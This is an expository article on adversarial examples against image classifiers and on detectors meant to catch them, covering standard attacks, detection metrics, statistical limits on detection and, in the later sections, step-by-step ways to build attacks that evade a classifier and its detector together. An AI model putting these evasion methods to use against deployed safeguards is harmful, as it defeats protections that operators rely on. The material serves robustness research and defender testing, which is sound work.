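# Detecting adversarial inputs: why a reliable statistic is hard to define, and how detectors should be tested

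## Adversarial inputs, detectors and the measures used to score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An altered picture can look the same as the original to a person and still get a different label, often with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and tries to catch such inputs. It computes a number from each input, called the detection statistic, and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold.

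Researchers have proposed many such statistics since about 2016. Many of them separated clean inputs (those not altered to fool the model) from adversarial ones in their creators' tests, but failed once an attacker took the detector into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all ten.

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved every pixel value up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the added noise alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the attack did not work by adding a faint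 image of a gibbon to the photograph.

Let C(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to a clean input x. An altered input x′ that is close to x is an untargeted adversarial example if C(x′) differs from C(x). It is a targeted one if C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The panda attack was untargeted because the attacker changed the image to move it away from the label "panda", without choosing "gibbon" in advance.

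### How much change counts as small

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Whether two images are close depends on the distance between their lists, and the two most common measures in this literature are the L∞ and L2 distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

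L∞ and L2 distances rank alterations differently. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of 1.74, while switching only one number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. A limit on L∞ allows a faint change everywhere, while a limit on L2 also allows a stronger change in a few places.

The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count x′ as a valid adversarial example if its distance from x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. The definition assumes that so small a change never alters what the picture really shows. They admit that this is a narrow model of real attacks. The author of a malicious program, for instance, can make large changes as long as the program still works. They argue, however,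 that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of bigger images, and its standard task has 1,000 classes.

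The public leaderboard RobustBench, from which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took models, sets an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Budgets on MNIST can be far larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

### Three standard attacks

The last layer of a classifier network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%. A loss function then measures how wrong the output is, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

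The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls when each number it depends on changes slightly. Training takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

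x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so every number in the image moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Their explanation of why such a small change has such a large effect starts with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. The effect grows with n while the L∞ distance stays at ε, and images have thousands of numbers. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the single step produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network.

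Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps in place of one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier. Each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any image that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget this only means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the whole run from several such points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That conjecture concerns attacks on a classifier's loss, with no detector in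 the picture.

Both of those methods fix a budget and look for the worst image inside it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks instead for the smallest change that succeeds. The L2 version, which is targeted, searches for the x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

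The distance term keeps x′ near the original. The term ℓ compares the logit Z of the target class t with the highest logit among all other classes. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 5, ℓ equals 2, and it falls to 0 when the two are equal. With κ set to 0, raising the target's logit further doesn't lower ℓ, so the result is an image that only just gets the wrong label. With a larger κ, ℓ keeps falling as the target's logit rises above the others, so the search produces what the literature calls high-confidence adversarial examples.

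The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the search barely changes the image and leaves its label intact. If c is too large, the distance term has too little influence and the result is far from the original. The attack finds a workable c by binary search. The attack is slower than the fast gradient sign method but much stronger, and an attacker can rewrite ℓ to target a detector as well as the classifier.

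For an attack with a fixed budget, researchers report the success rate at that budget. For an attack that seeks the smallest change, they also report the average distortion, which is the average size of the changes the attack made. A defense may then earn credit for forcing larger changes even if it stops none of the attacks.

### Why researchers turned to detection

An obvious defense against adversarial examples is a classifier that labels them correctly, but early attempts to build one failed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but new attacks that Carlini and Wagner built in 2016 succeeded against it every time. A year later, they wrote that no defense had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that this difficulty was why recent work had turned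 to detecting and rejecting them.

Detection seems easier than classifying altered inputs correctly. A detector only has to recognize that something is wrong with the altered picture, without working out that it shows a panda. The system can then refuse to answer or pass the picture to a person. In many designs the original classifier also stays unchanged, so ordinary users are affected only by false alarms.

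Correct classification under attack has improved since then, mostly through adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, but it still fails often enough to motivate detection. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 budget, the most robust keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, and the average is 53.44%. The most robust model scores 93.6% on clean images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. It still mislabels about a quarter of the test images under attack, even though CIFAR-10 contains only tiny pictures in ten classes. Larger systems are also vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled leading commercial models that process images and text, using attack techniques about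 a decade old.

### Scoring a detector

Here, a detector flags an input x when its detection statistic T(x) is greater than a threshold τ. It can err by flagging a clean input or by passing an adversarial one.

For a real pair of numbers, Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on CIFAR-10 that their designers had trained on examples of attacks, and found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant flagging 40% of clean ones. For 1,000 images of each kind, those rates give these counts:

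| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Clean inputs | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 700/1,000 or 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags, here 400/1,000 or 40%. Carlini and Wagner considered these two rates alone enough to call the detector a failure. A system that turns away two of every five honest users is of little use.

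Raising τ lowers both rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher statistic than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and three adversarial inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUC includes thresholds with false-positive rates that nobody would accept in practice, so it matters which error rates a paper reports.

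The TPR, and therefore the AUC, depends on which attack produced the adversarial inputs. The FPR does not, because it is measured on clean inputs at a given threshold. A detection rate of 98% therefore applies only to a particular attack with particular settings, and the same detector at the same threshold may catch nothing from a different attack.

Robust accuracy with detection is a stricter measure. It is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when clean and either classifies correctly or rejects under every change within the budget. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a detector that flags everything scores zero. Carlini and colleagues note that computing such worst-case quantities exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have instead. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find failures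 that these attacks missed.

### What the attacker knows

How strong an attack can be depends on what its designer knows about the defense. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. Such an attack is also called oblivious.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
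- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the parameters of both classifier and detector. This is the white-box setting.

An attacker with limited knowledge can still do well because adversarial examples tend to transfer, so an image that fools one model often fools another that was trained separately. The attacker can train a substitute classifier and detector on similar data, attack the substitute with full access, and try the resulting images on the real system. The levels of knowledge are also nested, so a detector that fails at one level will fail at every level above it. A detector that truly withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge will therefore withstand the less-informed ones too.

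An attack is adaptive if its designer created it after the defense was fixed, knowing how the defense works. Security engineers have long held that a defense should be tested against such attackers. Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The defender may use random numbers drawn anew for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

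By that standard, a test against a zero-knowledge attacker shows very little. In a 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum and see no justification for studying it as a threat model in its own right. Carlini had used the zero-knowledge attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. The 2019 paper expresses regret that this was not made explicit, and discourages later authors from citing the 2017 paper to justify such a weak test.

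## What a statistical test needs to know about the inputs it must catch

If the distribution P of clean inputs and the distribution Q of adversarial inputs are both known, statisticians know the best test for telling them apart. The test uses the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. This ratio measures how much more probable an input x is under Q than under P, and the test flags x when the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) review in *Minimax Robust Detection*, no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate.

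The designer of a detector can collect clean inputs and estimate P from them, but Q depends on the attack. If the attacker knows how the detector works, they choose the attack after the designer has fixed the test. A detector tuned on images from one attack tests P against one particular Q, and the lemma gives no reason to expect it to work against a different Q.

### A ceiling on every detector

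The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. "The detector flags the input" is one such event. Its probability under Q is the true-positive rate, and its probability under P is the false-positive rate. It follows that

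TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.10, a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs catches at most 15% of adversarial ones. Flagging every input for which q(x) is greater than p(x) reaches the limit exactly. No statistic, whether a sum of pixels or the output of a large neural network, can raise this limit, because, as Fauß and colleagues explain, processing an input cannot make the two distributions more different.

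An attacker usually has many ways to fool the classifier within the budget, and each produces its own distribution Q of adversarial inputs. The attacker can pick the Q closest to the clean distribution P, so the gap between TPR and FPR that a designer can guarantee is at most the smallest TV(P, Q). If some attack produces inputs that follow P exactly, this bound is zero, because every detector flags those inputs exactly as often as clean ones.

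### Planning for the worst distribution

A minimax test is chosen for its performance against the worst distribution the attacker could pick. To build one, the designer first describes the set of distributions available to the attacker. The designer then finds the least favourable one, which is the hardest to tell from P, and uses the likelihood-ratio test between it and P. When this works, every other distribution in the set is at least as easy to catch, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing the test.

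The method dates from 1965, when the statistician Peter Huber applied it to data in which an unknown share of the observations could be arbitrary outliers. He clipped the likelihood ratio to limit how far a single observation could sway the result. Fauß and colleagues warn that too small a set of distributions leaves out the one that actually occurs, while too large a set makes the designer prepare for so extreme a case that the test works badly under ordinary conditions. For photographs, the set is hard even to describe, because it depends on where the classifier makes mistakes near every image.

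### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a clean input consists of two independent standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂. To fool the classifier, an attacker must raise their sum by 4. The detector flags any input with x₂ above 2, which happens to 2.3% of clean inputs. The attacker can divide the 4 between the coordinates in any way:

| Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ | Distortion (L2) | Share caught |
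|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.3% |

A designer who tested only attacks on x₂ would report a detection rate of 97.7%. That figure would be correct, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma no test could detect those attacks more often at the same false-positive rate. But an attacker who knows the detector changes only x₁ and is flagged no more often than an honest user.

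An attacker who ignores the detector and wants the smallest change splits it equally between x₁ and x₂, for a distortion of 2.83. Avoiding the detector altogether takes a distortion of 4, which is 41% more. The statistic therefore increases the distortion needed to evade detection, but it doesn't separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. The attacker can also get much of the benefit from a smaller increase. Adding 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ takes 12% more distortion than the equal split and cuts the detection rate from 50% to 16%.

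A better statistic is the sum x₁ + x₂, because every successful attack must raise it by 4. Flagging sums above 2.83 gives the same false-positive rate of 2.3% and catches 79.6% of attacks, however the attacker divides the change. This is the minimax test, and the equal split is the least favourable attack. The designer accepts a detection rate below 97.7% in return for one that the attacker can't lower.

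*Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (Huang, 2026) gives a less obvious statistic of this kind. In one case, the attacker must move every coordinate of a normally distributed vector x by an odd multiple of some length r. The statistic is the sum of cos(πxⱼ/r) over all the coordinates. Every allowed change reverses the sign of each term, and so of the sum. In high dimensions, the sum is almost always positive for clean inputs, provided r is not too small, so a negative sum reveals the attack.

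Both statistics work because every successful attack must give them values that are rare among clean inputs. Image classifiers have no obvious statistic of this kind. An attack has to change the classifier's output, but clean pictures of the target class produce that output too. Suppose the two-coordinate inputs came in two equally common classes, one centred on (0, 0) and the other on (2, 2), and the classifier separated them by whether the sum of the coordinates exceeds 2. It would label 92% of clean inputs correctly. An attacker who moved every input of the first class by (2, 2) and every input of the second by (−2, −2) would make 92% of the labels wrong. Taken together, the altered inputs would follow the same distribution as the clean ones, so no detector could do better than chance.

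A change that large arguably turns an input into a real member of the other class, and a small budget is meant to prevent this. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the same kind of overlap: if an attacker can make one example from each class look identical, any rule can classify at most one of them correctly. A detector may reject both, but a formal reduction shows that being able to reject inputs makes the problem only slightly easier.

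### Attackers who see the input first

The shifts in the table are the same for every input, but a real attacker looks at each image before altering it. In *Can we spot a fake?*, Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024) study this kind of attacker. The input x is a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, and the attacker must add a vector of length at least r. The length of x is close to √n. If r is somewhat below 2√n, the attacker can almost always replace x by −x, a change of length about 2√n. Since −x has the same distribution as x, no test can detect the switch. If r is well above 2√n, the altered vector is abnormally long, and checking its length reveals the attack.

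In *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, Smirnov (2024) lets the attacker move each number up or down by a fixed amount a, or leave it alone. His formula gives the share of numbers that the attacker must be free to leave alone to avoid detection. For a = 1, a full standard deviation, that share is only about 0.9%, so the attacker can alter some 99% of the numbers and still produce a sample that looks entirely clean. If the attacker chose the moves before seeing the numbers, the numbers' average square would rise from 1 to 2, which a simple check would catch in a long sample. Smirnov's attacker has full access to the test but hardly benefits from it, because the best strategy is to ignore the test and imitate the clean distribution.

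These results show that a large change can leave no statistical trace, but they don't establish that such a change exists for photographs. The attackers in these models know the clean distribution exactly and don't have to produce a wrong label. Mendelson and colleagues extend their detection method to data from any distribution, but their hiding method requires independent and symmetric coordinates, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

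### Why a batch is easier to test than a single input

When inputs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so weak evidence from each one accumulates. Suppose an attack shifts a statistic by half a standard deviation. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a test on one input catches the attack only 13% of the time. Averaging the statistic over 50 attacked inputs leaves the shift the same but makes the noise about seven times smaller, which raises the detection rate to 97%.

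That calculation assumes that all 50 inputs are adversarial. If only one is, the average moves by a hundredth of a standard deviation and the detection rate falls to about 6%, barely above the false-positive rate. The operator also can't tell from a batch test which input to reject. A larger batch doesn't help if the adversarial inputs follow the clean distribution, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 for every input.

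An attacker might also adjust each input based on earlier ones, a setting that *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) examines. Adapting in this way does not always help the attacker. Fauß and colleagues note that when a set of distributions has a least favourable member in a strict sense, independent draws from that member are already the worst case.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied a batch test called maximum mean discrepancy to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. It reliably detected sets of 50 adversarial inputs made with the attacks of the time. They also argued that adversarial inputs must always differ statistically from normal ones, because if the adversarial inputs of a class followed the distribution the classifier had learned for that class, the classifier would label them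 correctly.

The argument concerns inputs sorted by their true class, which a detector does not know. In the two-class example above, the attack completely changes the distribution of each class but leaves the combined distribution unchanged. Grosse and colleagues recognized that their test could not judge a single input, so they trained the classifier itself to put adversarial inputs in an extra class.

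### What "adversarial" refers to

So far Q has stood for "the adversarial inputs" as if it were clear which inputs those are. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Writing C for the classifier's label and y for the true label, they are:

- **Prediction change:** C(x′) ≠ C(x). The alteration changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right.
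- **Corrupted instance:** C(x′) ≠ y(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original input.
- **Error region:** C(x′) ≠ y(x′). The answer differs from the true label of the altered input.

The definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original correctly and the alteration left the true label unchanged, but they can disagree otherwise. If someone redraws a sloppy 4 so that it becomes a 9, and the classifier labels it "9", the input is adversarial under the first two definitions even though the classifier is right. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a mistake. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually can't measure it, because nobody has labelled the altered inputs.

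A detector receives only x′, but these definitions all refer to the original input or to a true label as well. A test that computed the error-region definition exactly would have to determine whether the classifier's answer is right. With two classes, such a test would be a perfect classifier, because the other class would be correct whenever it flagged an answer. With more classes, a test that could check any proposed label would find the right one by trying each in turn. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) calls it "a paradox of sorts" that a definition precise enough to identify adversarial examples would already be a perfect defense.

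In practice, designers settle for a statistic that correlates with being adversarial. This is a reasonable way around the paradox, but the correlation holds for a particular Q, and the attacker can change Q.

### Unusual, altered and misclassified

Papers on detection often run together three claims about an input: that it is unusual, that someone altered it, and that the classifier gets it wrong. Each can be true without the others:

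| Input | Unusual | Altered | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panda photographed upside down in fog, labelled correctly | Yes | No | No |
| A holiday photo that its owner brightened slightly | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary test image that the classifier gets wrong | No | No | Yes |
| An attacked image that resembles clean ones in every measured respect | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the best classifiers make some ordinary mistakes on clean images, without any attacker. The last row also occurs in practice. Carlini and Wagner applied to CIFAR-10 a detector that scores how likely an image is, given the training images with the same label. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image scored as more likely than the clean image they made it from, so a test that flags unlikely images would more readily reject the originals.

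"Unusual" is ambiguous, because an input can have high probability density and still be unlike any real sample. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the origin, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that this explains why models trained to estimate the probability of images failed to distinguish their training data from other image datasets. It proposes testing whether an input resembles typical samples rather than whether its density is high. The paper reports some successes, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one model to another.

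Even without an attacker, the designer of a test for unusual inputs has never seen the distribution those inputs come from. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no learning guarantee for such tests can hold for all distributions. An attacker has a strong incentive to make the familiar and foreign distributions overlap, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when they do.

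### Adversarial changes can carry real evidence

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial changes alter patterns that help to predict the true label, rather than adding meaningless noise. Such changes are harder to catch with tests for unusual inputs than noise would be. Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from an image a feature, and call it useful if it correlates with the true label. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, this means that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, where f is the feature and y is the label of image x. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Otherwise it is non-robust, which means that it helps to predict labels in natural data but a small alteration to the image can reverse that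 correlation.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features:

1. They took the training images and chose a target class for each, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the images in the new training set look almost unchanged and the labels look wrong.
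4. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

The new classifier reached good accuracy. The visible content of the training images did not help it, and under the fixed rule that content pointed to the wrong class. The classifier must have learned from the small alterations, so they contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

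A picture of a panda altered so that a classifier labels it "gibbon" may contain some of the same evidence as real pictures of gibbons. A statistic that measures how well the image fits the class "gibbon" can then fall in the normal range. The combination of features is still odd, because the visible shape indicates a panda and the faint patterns indicate a gibbon. A detector could look for that conflict, but it would need a way to identify which features are reliable, and a classifier could use the same method to label the picture "panda".

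The explanation is incomplete, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote that researchers still had no consensus on the mechanism. They proposed superposition as the cause, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so can't keep them fully separate. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent.

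Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some attacks exploit quirks of one network. They made one set of adversarial images with ordinary projected gradient descent and another with an attack designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. They then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. The ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the network-specific images, 86% of which went back to the correct label.

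A detector that randomly altered each image and checked whether its label changed would therefore catch nearly all of the network-specific images and very few of the ordinary ones. The mix of these two kinds also depends on the attack's budget, ε. Against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Crawford and colleagues found many network-specific images at the smallest budgets, but most attacks at larger budgets used predictive features. So the same detector could do well in a test with a very small ε and fail in one with a larger ε, even with the same attack algorithm.

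## How an attack is built to fool a classifier and its detector together

To find out whether a detector withstands an informed attacker, its designer has to attack it with full access to both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector doesn't flag it. Most published tests adapt the gradient attacks described earlier. The hard part is expressing both conditions as a single number that the attack can lower.

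Without a detector, the attacker wants the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label. Gradient descent can't search directly within the wrong-label constraint, because it depends on the whole network. Projected gradient descent avoids this difficulty by swapping the goal and the constraint. It raises the loss as far as possible while clipping keeps the change within a fixed budget. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this swap no longer works once there is a detector. The attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector, and can turn one of these network-dependent conditions into the goal, but the other is still a constraint.

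### "Adversarial" as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one larger classifier. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the logit of class i, and let D(x) be the detector's own logit, which is positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. The combined function keeps all the class logits and adds one more class, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

Suppose there are two ordinary classes with logits 5 and 3:

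| Detector logit | Score of "adversarial" | Class with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 | "Adversarial" |
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | First class, with 5 |

A positive detector logit gives the extra class the highest score, and a negative one leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. This requires the largest class logit to be positive, because multiplying a negative number by 1.5 lowers it. The attacker can run the Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined function as if it were an ordinary network. If the target is the second class, the attack lowers the gap between the highest other score and the target's score. That gap is 7.5 − 3 = 4.5 in the first row and 5 − 3 = 2 in the second. It falls below zero only when the image has the target label and passes the detector.

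Carlini and Wagner chose this formula to limit how much the loss varies during the search. The best value for the constant c in their attack is roughly one divided by the size of the loss's gradient, so no single c works if the loss changes by several orders of magnitude. Probabilities vary that much, but logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude, so Carlini and Wagner built the extra score from logits and kept it mostly linear. The same formula failed against a detector whose statistic came from output probabilities, and they had to write a different loss for that detector.

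### Adding two losses

A more common approach adds a detector term to the classifier's loss. The attack then minimizes

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

where L is low when the classifier gives the target label t, g is the detection statistic minus its threshold, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. Recent papers still test detectors with such objectives. *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, uses detector-aware versions of four attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

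The attacker doesn't know in advance which values of λ will work, and the right value can change during a single search because the gradients change size. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that the gradient of the usual classification loss is often 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when two classes are almost tied. If the detector's gradient had a constant size of 0.1 and λ were 1, the detector term would be 10,000 times as strong as the classifier term at the start of an untargeted attack, and a tenth as strong near the boundary between classes.

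Even when the gradients stay the same size, the range of workable weights can be narrow. Suppose an attacker can alter an image in two directions, by amounts u and v, with a total L2 distance of at most 1.7. The classifier gives the wrong label once u exceeds 1, so its loss is 1 − u. The detector flags the image when 0.8u + 0.6v − 0.2 is above zero. The original image, with u = v = 0, has the right label and a detector score of −0.2. Minimizing the weighted sum exactly gives these results:

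| λ | u | v | Classifier loss | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.52 | −0.76 | −0.52 | 0.56 | Wrong label, flagged |
| 0.77 | 1.09 | −1.31 | −0.09 | −0.12 | Wrong label, not flagged |
| 1.00 | 0.54 | −1.61 | 0.46 | −0.74 | Right label, not flagged |

The attack succeeds only with weights between about 0.73 and 0.81. A designer who tried only 0.5 and 1 would see both attacks fail and might credit the detector with stopping them.

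Some tests don't vary the weight. *USAD* (2026) proposes a statistical detector and tests it by maximizing the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic. This amounts to setting λ to 1, whatever the scales of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner took more care with a detector that scores how likely an image is. They first made an image that fooled the classifier alone, then started a second search from it that included the detector, so that each phase could have its own constant. Their detector term fell to zero once the image scored as more likely than half of the training images, because making it even more likely would gain nothing.

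### Perturbation waste and two remedies

Bryniarski and colleagues use the term perturbation waste for an attack that satisfies one condition by a wide margin while the other remains unmet. In the last row of the table, for example, the detector score is far below zero but the classifier still gives the right label, so the attack has used its budget on a detector it had already evaded.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops the weighted sum. Each step lowers only the classifier loss if the classifier doesn't yet give the image the target label, and only the detector score if it does. The attack therefore doesn't need a λ, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is much larger than the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how such a mismatch can mislead an attack even without a detector, when one part of the loss dominates and steers the search to a point where the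 classifier is still correct.

In the example, selective descent first raises u to 1, which also raises the detector score to 0.6. Each unit step against the detector then lowers u by 0.8, so the attack has to step against the classifier again. With small steps, it zigzags to about u = 1 and v = −1, travelling a distance of about 4 to reach a point 1.41 from the original image.

The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. A step on the classifier loss uses

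∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

in place of ∇L. The subtracted term is the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the detector's gradient. What remains is at right angles to ∇g, so a small step leaves the detector score almost unchanged. Steps on the detector use the same formula with L and g exchanged.

In the example, a plain classifier step of length 1 raises u by 1 and the detector score by 0.8. An orthogonal step of the same length raises u by 0.6 and leaves the score at −0.2. Orthogonal descent goes in a straight line and fools the classifier at a distance of 1.67. Its path is more direct than that of selective descent, but it ends farther from the original because it never uses the 0.2 that the detector score could rise without triggering detection. With a budget of 1.5, selective descent would succeed and orthogonal descent would fail.

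Bryniarski and colleagues ran orthogonal descent and selective descent against three detectors. Orthogonal descent did better on two of them and selective descent on the other. Both methods are still in use. For example, *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective descent among its tests of a detector for models that process images and text.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the two goals conflict for part of their detector, which checks whether a network's layers are consistent with one another. They used the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On clean images the median was −0.03, so a step that helped fool the classifier had little effect on evading the detector. On images that already fooled the classifier, the median was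 −0.76. At that value, an orthogonal step makes about 65% of the progress of a plain step of the same length. If the gradients were exactly opposite, the subtraction would leave no step to take.

Yun and colleagues also found a case in which the older method, a weighted sum, was the stronger attack. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, their system kept 33.7% robust accuracy under orthogonal descent, but only 20.7% to 23.4% under a weighted sum, across the three weights they used. Testing with orthogonal descent alone would have overestimated the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues had warned against applying orthogonal descent blindly, since it is only one way to avoid waste and may not suit every detector.

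### Matching the features of a clean image

Another approach replaces both conditions with a single goal. The attacker picks a clean image x* from another class and alters x until the network processes it in nearly the same way as x*. If φ(x) stands for the numbers that a chosen layer produces for x, the attack minimizes

‖φ(x′) − φ(x*)‖₂²

while keeping x′ within the budget around x. Sabour and colleagues introduced this attack in 2016. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that it needs a target image and a layer rather than a target label. The review also reports that when the inventors reconstructed pictures from the altered images' internal features, the reconstructions resembled the target images.

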